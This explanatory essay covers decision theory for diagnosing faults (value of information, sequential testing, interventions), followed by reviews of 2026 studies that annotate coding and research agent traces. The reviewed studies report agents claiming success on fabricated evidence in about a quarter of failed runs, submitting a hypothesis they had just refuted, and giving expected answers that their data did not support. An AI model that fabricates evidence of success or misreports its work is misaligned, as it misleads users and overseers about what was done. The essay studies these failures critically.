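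The agent can check a graph to see whether database connections were saturated (at their limit) at 02:00. If B is true, the graph shows saturation with probability 0.9. If A or C is true, the probability is still 0.1, because a busy database sometimes reaches its limit harmlessly.

| Cause | Probability before | Chance of saturation on the graph | Probability after saturation | Probability after no saturation |
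|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shorter timeout | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| B: no free connections | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| C: network fault | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

The odds of B against A start at 3 to 5. Saturation is nine times as likely under B as under A, so seeing it moves the odds to 27 to 5. Each probability in the table is the explanation's starting probability times the chance of the result under that explanation, divided by the sum of these products. For saturation the products are 0.05, 0.27 and 0.02, which add up to 0.34, so the probability of B is 0.27 divided by 0.34, or 0.79.

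The odds of A against C stay at 5 to 2 whatever the graph shows, because saturation is equally likely under both explanations. If the graph shows no saturation, A's probability rises to 0.68 only because B's falls. The idea that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors is central to Bayesian reasoning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*.

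The error message "connection timed out" is about as likely under B and C as under A. If that probability is 0.95, multiplying all three starting probabilities by it leaves their proportions unchanged. The message is true and looks relevant, but an agent shouldn't quote it as support for A. A should stay at 0.5, even if the message appears a hundred times. Zlotnick describes the same problem late in an international crisis, when a country that only wants to frighten its neighbour is almost as likely to move troops as one that means to invade.

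Google's engineers used more informative evidence when one customer's app on a shared platform became slow. A platform fault should have slowed other apps on the same infrastructure too, but none had slowed down. This was evidence against a platform fault, even though every graph of the slow app would have been consistent with one.

### The price of acting now

Now the agent has to choose a fix. Assume that the right fix costs nothing, a wrong one costs 10 because the fault remains and the export fails again, and reading the graph costs 1.

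If the agent acts at once, its best choice is to fix A. It will be wrong half the time, so it loses 5 on average. Fixing B would lose 7 and fixing C would lose 8.

If it reads the graph first, it fixes B when it sees saturation and A when it doesn't. It is then wrong if the graph shows saturation but the cause is A or C, which has a probability of 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, or if the graph shows none but the cause is B or C, which has a probability of 0.03 + 0.18 = 0.21. The total probability of a mistake is 0.28, so the average loss is 2.8, or 3.8 with the test's cost of 1 included. The test is worth up to 2.2, the difference between 5 and 2.8, so the agent should run it. A test that always identified the true cause would be worth 5, the most any test can be worth. Course notes from the University of Illinois' *Techniques for Engineering Decisions* call this upper bound the expected value of perfect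 information.

Suppose the starting probabilities are instead 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. Saturation would lower A to 0.77 and raise B to 0.22, and no saturation would raise A to 0.98. The agent would fix A in either case, so reading the graph would use 1 unit and gain nothing. The agent should fix A without the test, but it still shouldn't report A as confirmed, because the explanation is inferred and will be wrong about one time in twenty.

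In this second case, saturation would have made the agent noticeably less sure, but the test would still have been worthless. The value of information depends on how it affects decisions, so it need not match how much uncertainty the information removes. *Information Systems in Management Science* credits this point to Andrew Vazsonyi.

In general, write L(a) for the average loss from action a on present evidence, L(a | r) for its average loss after test result r, and P(r) for the probability of that result. Then:

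> value of a test = min over a of L(a) − Σ over r of P(r) × [min over a of L(a | r)]

The first term is the loss from the best action available now. The second is the average loss if the agent chooses the best action after seeing the test's result. The agent should run the test if the difference exceeds the test's cost. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies an equivalent rule to language-model agents and includes "commit now" as a zero-cost option.

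Asking the user a question is also a test. *Value of Information* (2026) uses the same principle to decide when an agent should ask before acting, instead of the common method of asking whenever confidence falls below a threshold. A threshold doesn't account for whether the answer could change what the agent does.

Before subtracting the test's cost, the value of information can't be negative, because the agent could always ignore it. This holds only if the test doesn't change the situation, an assumption that *The Value of Knowledge* states explicitly. Debugging tests often violate this assumption. For example, Google warns that turning on detailed logging to investigate a slow service may slow it further, and then nobody can tell whether the fault or the logging caused the further slowdown.

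### When to stop testing

After each test, the agent has new probabilities and must decide again whether to act or run another test. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem.

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out an influential version during the Second World War. The investigator examines observations as they arrive, instead of fixing their number in advance, and continues until the evidence is strong enough to choose between two courses of action. Investigators decide what risks of a wrong choice they will accept (Wald, 1945, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*). The procedure in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) multiplies the likelihood ratios together and stops when the product passes an upper or a lower limit. For a 5% risk of error in each direction, the limits are about 19 and 1/19. In the choice between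 B and A, one saturated graph gives a ratio of 9, which isn't enough. A second, independent result of the same strength brings the product to 81, and the agent can stop. Opening the same graph again doesn't count, since any fault in it would still be there.

Wald's test starts from tolerable error rates, whereas Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) combines probabilities with economic consequences to put a numerical value on reducing any uncertainty. With Howard's approach, the agent stops testing when no remaining test, or series of tests, is worth more than it costs. Two tests can be valuable together even when neither is worth anything alone. If A has a probability of 0.95, one saturated graph would not change the action, but two independent saturated readings would make B likelier than A. The pair is worth about 0.15, far less than the assumed cost of 1 per test. If each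 test cost 0.01, the pair would be worth running, but an agent that looks only one test ahead would stop without running either.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether a small language model could handle such a choice. One of three boxes held a prize. The model could open a box immediately or first check one, which multiplied the eventual prize by a discount factor between 0 and 1. The paper compares opening a box to fixing a suspected bug directly, and checking one to writing a test first. If the chance that a particular box holds the prize exceeds the discount factor, the model should open it, because even a check that was certain to locate the prize would leave a smaller expected prize. When no box's chance exceeds the discount factor, opening the likeliest box can still be better than checking it, although the paper says to check. For example, with chances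 of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.5, opening the first box wins 0.4 of the prize on average, while checking it first wins only 0.35.

The model followed the paper's policy in 23% of cases when the prompt left out the starting probabilities, and in 94% when the prompt included them. Choosing well requires those probabilities, so the gap mostly shows that the model could do the calculation once it had them. Without written reasoning, it matched the policy only 20% of the time, even with the probabilities. In a second task, reading data files of unknown format, the model always ran a test before its first attempt when the prompt left out the probabilities, however much tests cost relative to attempts. This over-testing is the opposite of premature commitment, but both come from failing to weigh cost against uncertainty.

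### When a wrong fix can't be undone

The calculation so far charged 10 for any wrong fix, but a rollback that deletes customers' data does far more harm. Let a mistaken rollback cost 100, while a mistaken attempt to fix B or C still costs 10. (A correct rollback may lose the data too, which would strengthen the case against it.)

Acting on A without testing now loses 50 on average. Adding connections, the fix for B, loses 7, so an agent that doesn't test should do that first, even though it thinks A is more likely. Reading the graph before acting lowers the average loss to 5.5, not counting the cost of the test. If the graph shows saturation, the agent should add connections. If it doesn't, the agent should treat the failure as C, a network fault, and run the job again later, even though A is more than twice as likely.

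The graph is now worth 1.5, less than before, because it can't distinguish A from C and the agent won't risk a rollback on its result. A perfect test is worth 7, up from 5. The irreversible action makes a test that singles out A more valuable. If only A and C remained, the rollback would be the better choice only if A were more than about 91% likely.

Delay can do permanent harm too. Google tells its engineers that in a major outage they should first get the system working as well as possible, saving logs and other evidence as they go, and then look for the cause. If a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery, freezing the system can be better than letting it run. The arithmetic should subtract the damage done while the agent investigates from the test's benefit. With the original numbers, the agent should act without the graph if waiting for it would lose more than 2.2.

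### Watching and intervening

The connection graph records what happened. An agent can also change the system and see what follows, which Google calls "treating" it. The two kinds of test support different conclusions about causes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the difference with a barometer. A low reading predicts a storm because low air pressure produces both. If someone moves the needle by hand, the reading no longer depends on the pressure, so it no longer predicts the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the first case as P(storm | reading = low) and the second as P(storm | do(reading = low)). The "do" means that someone has set the value from outside, so its usual causes no longer affect it. The first probability is high, and the second is the ordinary chance of a storm.

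Deploys could similarly predict export failures without causing them. If the company deploys at the end of the month, when accounting reports also use up the database's connections, the records might show that the job fails more often on nights after a deploy, even though deploying on a quiet night would do no harm.

A change is informative about a cause only if it changes that cause and nothing else that matters. The philosopher James Woodward set out four conditions for such an intervention. Applied to a rollback as a test of whether the timeout makes the job fail, they are:

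1. The rollback alone must determine the timeout. It doesn't if another settings file overrides the value.
2. The rollback must not affect the job by a route that bypasses the timeout. It does if it restarts the service and so frees the connections.
3. Nothing that affects the job by another route may have caused the rollback. This fails if the agent waited to roll back until the provider announced that the network had recovered.
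4. The rollback must leave the job's other causes as they were. It doesn't if it also brings back an older version of the export code.

The encyclopedia's example for the second condition is a drug that does nothing, given to patients who recover faster because they have received a treatment. Similarly, the restart that comes with a rollback can fix a problem even if undoing the change does nothing.

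### Why a successful rollback proves little

Suppose the original numbers hold again, and the agent rolls back the deploy and runs the job. If A is true, the job succeeds with probability 0.95. If B is true, the restart has freed the connections, and the job succeeds with probability 0.9. If C is true, the network has probably recovered by now, so we assume a probability of 0.8.

The job succeeds. The products are 0.475, 0.27 and 0.16, so A's share of the total is 0.52, up from 0.50. The agent has learned almost nothing about the cause, because the likelihood ratio of A against B is barely above 1. Only a failed run could have taught it much, by lowering A to 0.26, though people tend to feel that the matter is closed once they see a fix work.

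The rollback may still have been sensible. If it gets the job running under all three explanations, the agent can deliver tonight's data without knowing which is true. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026), an evaluation on 302 incidents, separates the question of what failed from whether a chosen action repairs it, and notes that a restart directly suits some kinds of fault. Reverting a change is also a common remedy in the incidents behind *Diviner* (2026), a system for diagnosing faults in large infrastructure. When the exact cause is still open, its agent is designed to return a useful causal direction or the next test that would discriminate between explanations. For the export, such a report would read: "The job runs again after a rollback. The cause is still open. The next test is to restart the new version and run the job."

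That test works like a placebo. The agent restarts the service, as a rollback would, but keeps the new version and its shorter timeout. Only A predicts another failure. With the same numbers, a failure raises the probability of A to 0.87 and a success lowers it to 0.05. If the job fails, the agent still has to switch to the old timeout and back, restarting each time, in case something else changed between the runs. Some scaffolds automate this kind of intervention and rerun.

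The agent should do all this on a copy of the system if it can, so that customers don't receive duplicate files. Google's engineers add that reproducing a failure on demand is often impossible in a live system, because the failure needs a rare combination of conditions or because more downtime is unacceptable. They often have to settle for probable causes.

### Where the numbers come from

The starting probabilities are guesses, but the decision often stays the same over a wide range of them. With A at 0.5, the graph is worth its cost of 1 for any probability of B from about 0.17 to 0.5, so the agent needs only a rough estimate. But models can be badly wrong even about their own knowledge. Ding and colleagues asked a model how sure it was that it could answer factual questions, and its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 0.62 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adjusting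 the stated confidence using questions with known answers cut the gap to 0.03. That correction needs many past cases with verified answers, which few teams have for the causes of their outages.

The likelihoods are harder to supply, because hardly anyone knows how often a connection graph shows saturation when connections have actually run out. If the graph records only one reading every five minutes and catches half of such episodes instead of nine in ten, the value of checking it drops from 2.2 to 1.0, which is equal to the cost. The agent also has to know which pieces of evidence are independent. An alert generated from the error log adds no evidence beyond the log itself, so an agent that multiplies in both counts the same fact twice. Zlotnick found that analysts tend to believe reports from unreliable sources when the reports suit the hypothesis they already hold.

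The calculation also assumes that the list of causes is complete. *value of information four examples*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls this the "small world" assumption. This is the bad lot problem again. If the true cause is D, the database's changed address, then the probabilities of A, B and C still add up to 1 and are all wrong. The agent could set aside 0.1 for "something else", but it would then need to estimate how likely saturation is under a cause that nobody has named. Zlotnick's analysts had this difficulty with catch-all hypotheses such as "no invasion", which covered both a quiet neighbour and one applying every pressure short of war. The same troop movement was unlikely if the neighbour was quiet and quite likely if it was applying pressure. In his account, analysts split the catch-all into parts. For the export, the agent would do this by finding out what else changed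 that night.

Even a complete list may describe the causes badly, since Google's engineers think it quite likely that several factors caused a failure together. The list of tests can also be incomplete. Liu and colleagues point out that the rule can rank the actions a scaffold makes available but can't add a missing one. If the export agent can read logs and roll back deploys but can't restart the new version unchanged, it can't run the test that would best distinguish A from B.

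## What annotated records of coding and research agents show

An agent can use decision theory to work out when an explanation is worth testing. To learn what agents do in practice, researchers label traces of their runs step by step, marking where the agent assumed something, where it ran a test and what it did with the result. Two large studies of this kind appeared in 2026. One identified the step where each coding agent's run went wrong, and the other mapped how research agents connected their hypotheses with their evidence.

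### The step where a coding run goes wrong

The run in which an agent misread "sudo: not found" comes from a collection of 1,794 traces that Zhao and colleagues assembled with the benchmark Terminal-Bench. Its 240 tasks require an agent to type commands in an isolated computing environment, and automatic tests then check only the environment's final state. The team combined seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three scaffolds, and kept the 89 tasks that all 21 combinations had completed. Of the 1,794 runs, 1,184 failed.

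For each failed run, annotators marked three steps:

- The decisive error is the mistake that determined the failure. It need not be the first mistake in the run.
- Lock-in is the point after which the agent never got back on course. It means that nobody observed a recovery, which is weaker than saying that recovery was impossible.
- The first visible sign is the earliest output that showed something had gone wrong.

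Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for them. Two people then independently read each failed trace, checked the evidence and settled the final labels. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label. That is high, but they probably agreed more than they would have without a shared draft.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, lock-in (when the run stopped being recoverable) at step 12, and the first visible sign at step 16. The gap between error and lock-in varied widely across runs, which is why the median gap was only one step even though the two medians are five steps apart. About 39% of runs locked in at the decisive error, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps after it.

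In the run where a command to enter a repository failed silently, an unusually long time passed before any sign of the failure appeared. The agent, GPT-5, ran the command at step 2. A successful move also prints nothing, so the empty output was about equally likely whether or not the move had worked. Running "pwd", which prints the current directory, would have shown whether it had. At step 6 the agent tried to create a branch with the version-control program git and again saw no output, although git normally prints a line when it switches to a new branch. The annotators marked this step as the point of lock-in. No error message appeared until step 23, when git refused to add the website's files because the directory was not a repository.

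### False premises and wrong repairs

The annotators also assigned each decisive error a cause.

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| False premise: acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Knowledge gap | 24.0% |
| Neglect of a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Sound strategy, poorly carried out | 8.8% |
| Obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misread output | 4.4% |
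| Ignored contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before a basic check | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

Zhao and colleagues call an error "epistemic" when the agent already had the information it needed or could easily have got it. The category covers false premises, neglected requirements, misread output, ignored evidence and premature action. These errors account for 57.9% of the failures, with the share ranging from 44% to 80% across the 21 combinations of model and scaffold.

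A false premise is the closest of these causes to an untested explanation, but the category is broader. An agent that wrongly assumes a file is in a certain folder has a false premise, but it hasn't explained anything. The 30.7% is also a share of failures, so it doesn't measure the risk of leaving an assumption unchecked. Agents make unchecked assumptions in successful runs too, and nobody counted the ones that turned out to be true.

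The rest of the sudo run shows how a check can miss a false premise. After concluding that it lacked permission, the agent built the shared directory inside its own home folder and applied the access rules there. It then printed that directory's rules, which were all in place, but this check could not have revealed that the directory was in the wrong location. The printout also gave the location as /root, the administrator's home folder, so the agent had almost certainly been running as the administrator from the start and did not need sudo. The command "whoami", which prints the current user's name, would have distinguished "I lack permission" from "this machine has no sudo program".

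Most failed runs went on for some time after lock-in. The annotators sorted them by what the agent mainly did from then on.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could no longer change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
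| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success on fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem had noticed that something was wrong but settled on a mistaken cause. Each repair was plausible if the diagnosis was right, so the agents kept trying new repairs without testing the diagnosis. Of the forms of premature commitment, this one wasted the most steps, accounting for 39% of those that Zhao and colleagues count as wasted. In the largest group, the agents did run checks, but too late to help. Telling them to check more often might not have saved those runs.

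Fabrication was more common than the last row suggests, because it also occurred alongside other behaviours. It appeared in 26% of failed runs, and in 84% of those it began at or after lock-in, so an agent that invented evidence of success had usually already failed for some other reason.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

Mistakes were common in successful runs as well. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% included at least one error from which the agent recovered, typically within five steps. Failed attempts at recovery lasted a median of 12 steps.

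Signs of error, such as an error message, appeared in about the same share of successful runs (74%) as failed ones (72%). But the agent responded to at least one sign before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Zhao and colleagues infer that recovery depends less on whether an error is visible than on whether the agent acts on it.

The gap is large, but the comparison favours the successful runs. A successful run never locks in, so a response at any point presumably counts, whereas in a failed run responses count only if they come before lock-in. The first visible sign in failed runs often came after lock-in, so some of those agents had nothing to respond to in time.

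Task difficulty may also explain part of the gap. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 traces from 19 coding agents that had all attempted the same 500 tasks. Earlier researchers had reported that failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. But when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, successful runs tended to be longer. The earlier pattern had appeared because hard tasks made runs both longer and more likely to fail. Agents that read the surrounding code before editing and did more validation still succeeded more often. This supports the advice to check, although stronger models may both check more and solve more.

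To test whether an observer could catch the error in time, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening parts of 600 runs and asked whether each had already locked in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it missed most of the runs that had locked in and hardly ever gave a warning beforehand. It caught 15% of the failures caused by a false premise when it knew only the task's name, and 32% when it had the task's core requirements. A false assumption is hard to see from the agent's behaviour alone, because everything the agent does afterwards is consistent with it.

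### How research agents treat evidence

Coding tasks often have a test suite that will eventually expose a mistake, but a scientist investigating an unknown substance has to decide which experiments would show that an idea is wrong. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, therefore built environments in eight scientific domains. Some mainly require an agent to carry out a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or training a model to predict a material's properties. Others require the agent to form hypotheses. In one, the agent adds reagents to a solution to identify its metal ions, and the environment calculates the colours and precipitates from real chemical equilibria. In another, the agent works out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

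The team ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in two simple scaffolds and calculated success rates from more than 25,000 runs. The findings about reasoning come from a sample of about 620 traces, all from a scaffold in which the model writes out its reasoning before it uses a tool.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each trace in two passes. In the first, it marked every hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment and commitment. In the second, it drew arrows between them, for example from a hypothesis to the test that addressed it, from a piece of evidence to the judgment it informed, or from an old hypothesis to its revision. A program then searched the resulting graphs for predefined patterns. A hypothesis with no arrow to a test is an untested claim, and a piece of evidence with no arrow to any later conclusion is evidence the agent did not use.

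| Pattern found in the trace | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Evidence not taken up | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No belief ever updated | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Belief revised after a refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Ríos-García and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 requested all the structures that matched a molecule's formula and received 20, including the right one. It wrote that it would compare the list with its data, but did a side calculation instead and then guessed structures one at a time without using the list.

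In another run, the same model proposed a structure containing an isopropyl group and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three. The model wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted that structure anyway, reasoning that simulations are approximate. It had run a test that could rule out the structure, understood the result and stated the correct conclusion, so its only mistake was not acting on that conclusion.

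The planning-style agent in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) spent 83% of the steps in its research loop on tests and none on updating a stated belief. It went straight from test results to new hypotheses or new tests.

But an agent can correct a mistake without recording that it did, as in one example from Ríos-García and colleagues. GPT-4o was setting up a molecular simulation and mistook a directory for the data file it needed. Several errors later, the simulator reported that it had lost all its atoms, and the agent blamed the heating rate. The researchers count six hypotheses and no revisions in this trace, and they say that the mistake about the directory persisted. Yet the script that lost the atoms pointed to a file inside that directory, so the agent had evidently corrected the mistake without writing down that it had been wrong. Its theory about the heating rate was still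 untested, but "no belief ever updated" is too strong a description of the run.

### Why the percentages are so high

The labelling method probably exaggerates how often agents ignore evidence. The labelling model was instructed to leave out any arrow it was unsure about, and the main faults consist of missing arrows. Every tool output also counted as evidence, including routine messages that require no response. This may be why evidence went unused in 82% of traces from procedural tasks but only 60% of traces from tasks that depend on hypotheses, where one would expect ignored evidence to matter more.

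The rates also count whole traces. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the 68% is the share of tasks in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. A longer run offers more chances to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best of the three models and used the most tools, but also had the highest rate of unused evidence.

An earlier study of coding agents counted individual steps instead, and its figures look much milder. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, took 40 traces from each of three program-repair agents, 2,822 steps in total. They labelled how each thought related to the action that followed, and how each result affected the next thought and action. Depending on the agent, 3% to 7% of results had no influence on the next thought.

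The two studies may nevertheless describe much the same behaviour. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of ignoring the result of each step, its chance of ignoring at least one over 23 steps, about the average length in Bouzenia and Pradel's sample, is 1 − 0.95²³, or 69%. The definitions differ, so the close match with 68% is partly luck. Still, the same agent can use 95% of its results and ignore evidence in two-thirds of its runs. Neither percentage measures whether the ignored result was the one that would have overturned the explanation, which is what matters.

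The 71% figure for beliefs that never changed is also hard to interpret, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no reason to revise it, and many of the procedural tasks hardly call for a hypothesis. The most informative figure is probably the 63% rate of untested claims in the tasks that do depend on hypotheses.

Three experts checked the labels on 25 traces. They agreed with one another on 92.6% of items and with the model on 95.7%, but Cohen's kappa between the experts was only 0.067, barely above chance. Ríos-García and colleagues explain that the experts judged almost every label correct, which lowers kappa even when people seldom disagree. They prefer an adjusted version, which was 0.853. Their explanation is fair, but the low kappa does mean that when one expert objected to a label, the others usually didn't object to the same one. The experts' approval of the arrows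 the model drew is also little evidence that it didn't leave others out. The appendix also gives conflicting figures for some rates. Its table lists revision after a refutation at 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for GPT-4o, while the text gives 4% and 1%.

The traces show that these agents sometimes left central claims untested and sometimes overrode a clear refutation, as readers can see in the examples. How often they did so is much less certain.

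### Repairs without tests

Bouzenia and Pradel also found habits that would prevent a programmer from learning whether a repair had worked. Two of the agents they studied, OpenHands and AutoCodeRover, sometimes wrote one fix after another without testing in between, and AutoCodeRover's design included no testing stage. OpenHands also sometimes wrote a test to reproduce the bug without confirming that the test failed on the faulty program. If such a test passes after the repair, it may also have passed beforehand.

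For the third agent, RepairAgent, only 0.9% of results had no effect on the next action in successful runs, compared with 6.5% in failed runs. Mismatches between what an agent wrote and what it then did were rare for all three agents, at 1% to 4% of steps, but were more frequent in failed runs.

One such mismatch caused RepairAgent to discard a tested fix. At step 5 of a run on a bug in a file-compression library, it wrote that its fix had succeeded and all the tests had passed. It then tried to refine the fix and submitted an empty one by mistake. At step 6 it wrote that the previous fixes had not worked and the bug was still there. It continued until step 38, although the fix from step 5 was correct. An agent that marked its claims as tested or untested might have gone back to that fix. RepairAgent ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. The whole sample contained only about 30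 successful runs, so small differences between groups mean little.

### Starting a run with someone else's reasoning

Annotation can show that ignored evidence and failure occur together, but not that one causes the other. So Ríos-García and colleagues also altered the agents' histories. They ran each task 15 times and kept the successful and failed traces from tasks with success rates between 20% and 80%. They then started new runs with part of one of these traces already in the conversation, either the first one or two steps or everything except the last one or two. The scaffold re-executed the old tool calls to put the environment in the right state, and the agent had no indication that another run had produced the reasoning.

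Starting with one or two steps from a successful run raised the agents' success rate at training a model to predict material properties, but made little or no difference when they had to identify ions or molecules. On those two identification tasks, agents did better only when they inherited nearly all of a successful run, which left little work to do. When they inherited nearly all of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or lower on the identification tasks but stayed at 40% or above on the material-properties task.

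When Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents nearly complete successful traces, the agents reached the right answer more often. The researchers conclude that poor reasoning persists even with such traces, but their experiment doesn't show this because it didn't measure how often agents left claims untested.

The failed traces are more relevant to premature commitment. The researchers chose each inherited trace at random, so what the agent inherited did cause the drop in success. They suggest that erroneous reasoning anchors the agent, meaning it continues from a mistaken explanation already in its history. This is plausible and fits the way a guess at step 3 becomes part of the input at step 4.

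But the inherited steps also used up resources. In the ion task, the agent has a limited amount of sample, and after a full set of misguided experiments there may not be enough left to test a better idea. To separate the two effects, someone could replay the old tool calls without the old reasoning. If the success rate recovered, the written explanation would be the cause of the earlier failures.

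### Correct results with wrong explanations

An agent can also reach a correct result and explain it wrongly. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave agents a simulated light detector buried in ice and asked whether they could use photon arrival times to distinguish muons from electrons, which both produce flashes of light as they pass. Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 twenty times with four different prompts, and two Gemini 2.5 models four times each. In four of the Claude runs and three of the Gemini runs, the agent's result held up on its own data but its explanation didn't.

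Three of the four Claude cases came from the five runs with an open-ended prompt, and the agents in those three made the same mistake. A muon's flash has a sharp front edge, so a good way to recognise it is to measure the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. The agents instead measured the share that arrived in the first 20% to 25% of each flash's duration. At a distance of 10 metres, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which the agents took as a sign that electrons produce the sharper front edge.

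The real reason was the number of photons. An electron's flash contained about eight times as many as a muon's, so it was more likely to include a few very late ones. These stretched the duration of the flash, so nearly all the other photons fell into its first quarter. At 25 metres, where the two particles produced similar numbers of photons, the difference disappeared. None of the three agents had applied the one-nanosecond measure to their own data at 10 metres. When Eulig did, the share was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, the opposite of what the agents' explanation predicted.

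The fourth Claude case shows that an agent can treat someone else's claim more critically than its own. The prompt contained a false hint that electrons would have the larger share of early photons. All five agents that received this hint tested and rejected it. One of them then chose a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, and justified it by claiming that the muon's path spreads its light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but the agent's own table gave a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

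Eulig proposes a simple check for such cases, which is to derive a prediction from the agent's explanation for a condition that the agent did not use to support it, then compare the prediction with data. An explanation that passes has been tested but is not necessarily confirmed. This check exposed four of the seven wrong explanations. The other three required a second calculation with the one-nanosecond measure, which is possible only when someone already knows a sound measure. Eulig devised both checks after finding the seven cases, so catching all seven does not show how well the checks would work on new ones.

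The study used five runs for each prompt, and one person decided which explanations were wrong, so it can't show how common the problem is. But it is good evidence that the problem exists, because readers can recalculate the contradictions from the published data. An outcome measure confined to 10 metres would not have revealed them.

Bansal and Balaji (2026), in *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, also found that models with similar success rates can work in different ways. They published 558 traces of models working on scientific tasks, in which each step has fields for reasoning, errors, changes of strategy and stated confidence. Other models judged the answers and rated GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as successful on 84% to 89% of the tasks. But Claude averaged 2.5 steps with errors per run, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.08.

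Most of Claude's errors were failed tool calls, such as broken code, which have little to do with untested explanations. To find errors of reasoning, Bansal and Balaji searched for phrases such as "let me correct", so an agent that notices and admits a mistake gets a worse record than one that never notices. Half of the runs by the three main models lasted no more than two steps, and the web search was simulated, with the models supplying the results from memory. The collection is better for showing what a useful record should contain than for measuring how well agents test their ideas.

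### Judging a run after it has ended

Annotators usually know that a run failed before they look for the mistake. An assumption that seemed reasonable at step 7 then looks like an obvious error, though they would not notice it in a successful run. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) borrows a stricter definition from research on teams of agents, in which the decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Annotators can't be sure which step that is just by reading the record. When researchers asked language models to find such steps, the models found fewer than 15% of them.

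The alternative is to rerun the agent. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), researchers restarted agents from different points in 47 failed coding runs to see where the chance of success was lost. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run. That is close to Zhao and colleagues' result of step 7 in a typical run of 27, and it makes their conclusion that failures begin early more credible. But people and models who read the traces did not always agree that a mistake had occurred. GPT-6 Astra answered "no mistake" for one trace, a human annotator for seven and Claude Opus 5.5 for 11, though they did not all label the same set.

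Another risk is that a model labelling an agent's reasoning may share the agent's blind spots. In the science study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled its own traces along with the others. Newer models can also be unreliable reviewers. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of the wrong work, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 40% of the wrong work and rejected 58% of the correct work.

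Even a perfect label describes only what the agent wrote. The thought written before an action may not be what led the model to take it, and an agent may rule out a rival explanation without mentioning it. The problem is worse with recent models because their developers generally no longer release the raw reasoning. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that develop games, had to base its analysis on summaries, visible messages and tool use. An annotator who finds no test of a hypothesis in such a record can't tell whether the agent never considered one or the summary omitted it. Tool calls remain visible, so annotators can still judge whether an agent ran an experiment more reliably than whether it considered one.

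### Newer models

Developers have since replaced nearly all the models in these studies. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 from 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated either of the two large studies on the leading models of late 2026. Of the three models in the science benchmark, only GPT-OSS-120B ran as a reasoning model, working through a problem at length before answering, and it is far from the strongest available. Science News was therefore not quite right that the benchmark had yet to show how agents with reasoning models would perform.

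Coding agents show signs of improvement. In *GameXpert-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 had no dominant type of failure and routinely looked for problems nobody had pointed out. GPT-5.6 more often stopped after dealing with the problems it already knew about, which is a milder form of the danger Chamberlin described, stopping after finding one real cause.

The newest evidence on research agents is less encouraging, and the method behind it doesn't depend on reading their reasoning. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers gave agents three versions of the same scientific question: one with the original data, one without the data that supported the expected answer, and one with data that pointed the other way. An agent that reasons from its evidence should change its answer when the evidence changes, but only 61% of runs followed the reversed data, and 30% kept the original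 answer. When the crucial data were missing, agents often reported that the remaining data did not support an answer and then gave the expected answer anyway.

Keeping the original answer is sometimes reasonable, because a scientist may suspect data that contradict well-established biology. But the scientist would normally mention that suspicion, and most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict.

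## Diagnosis benchmarks in which the true cause is known

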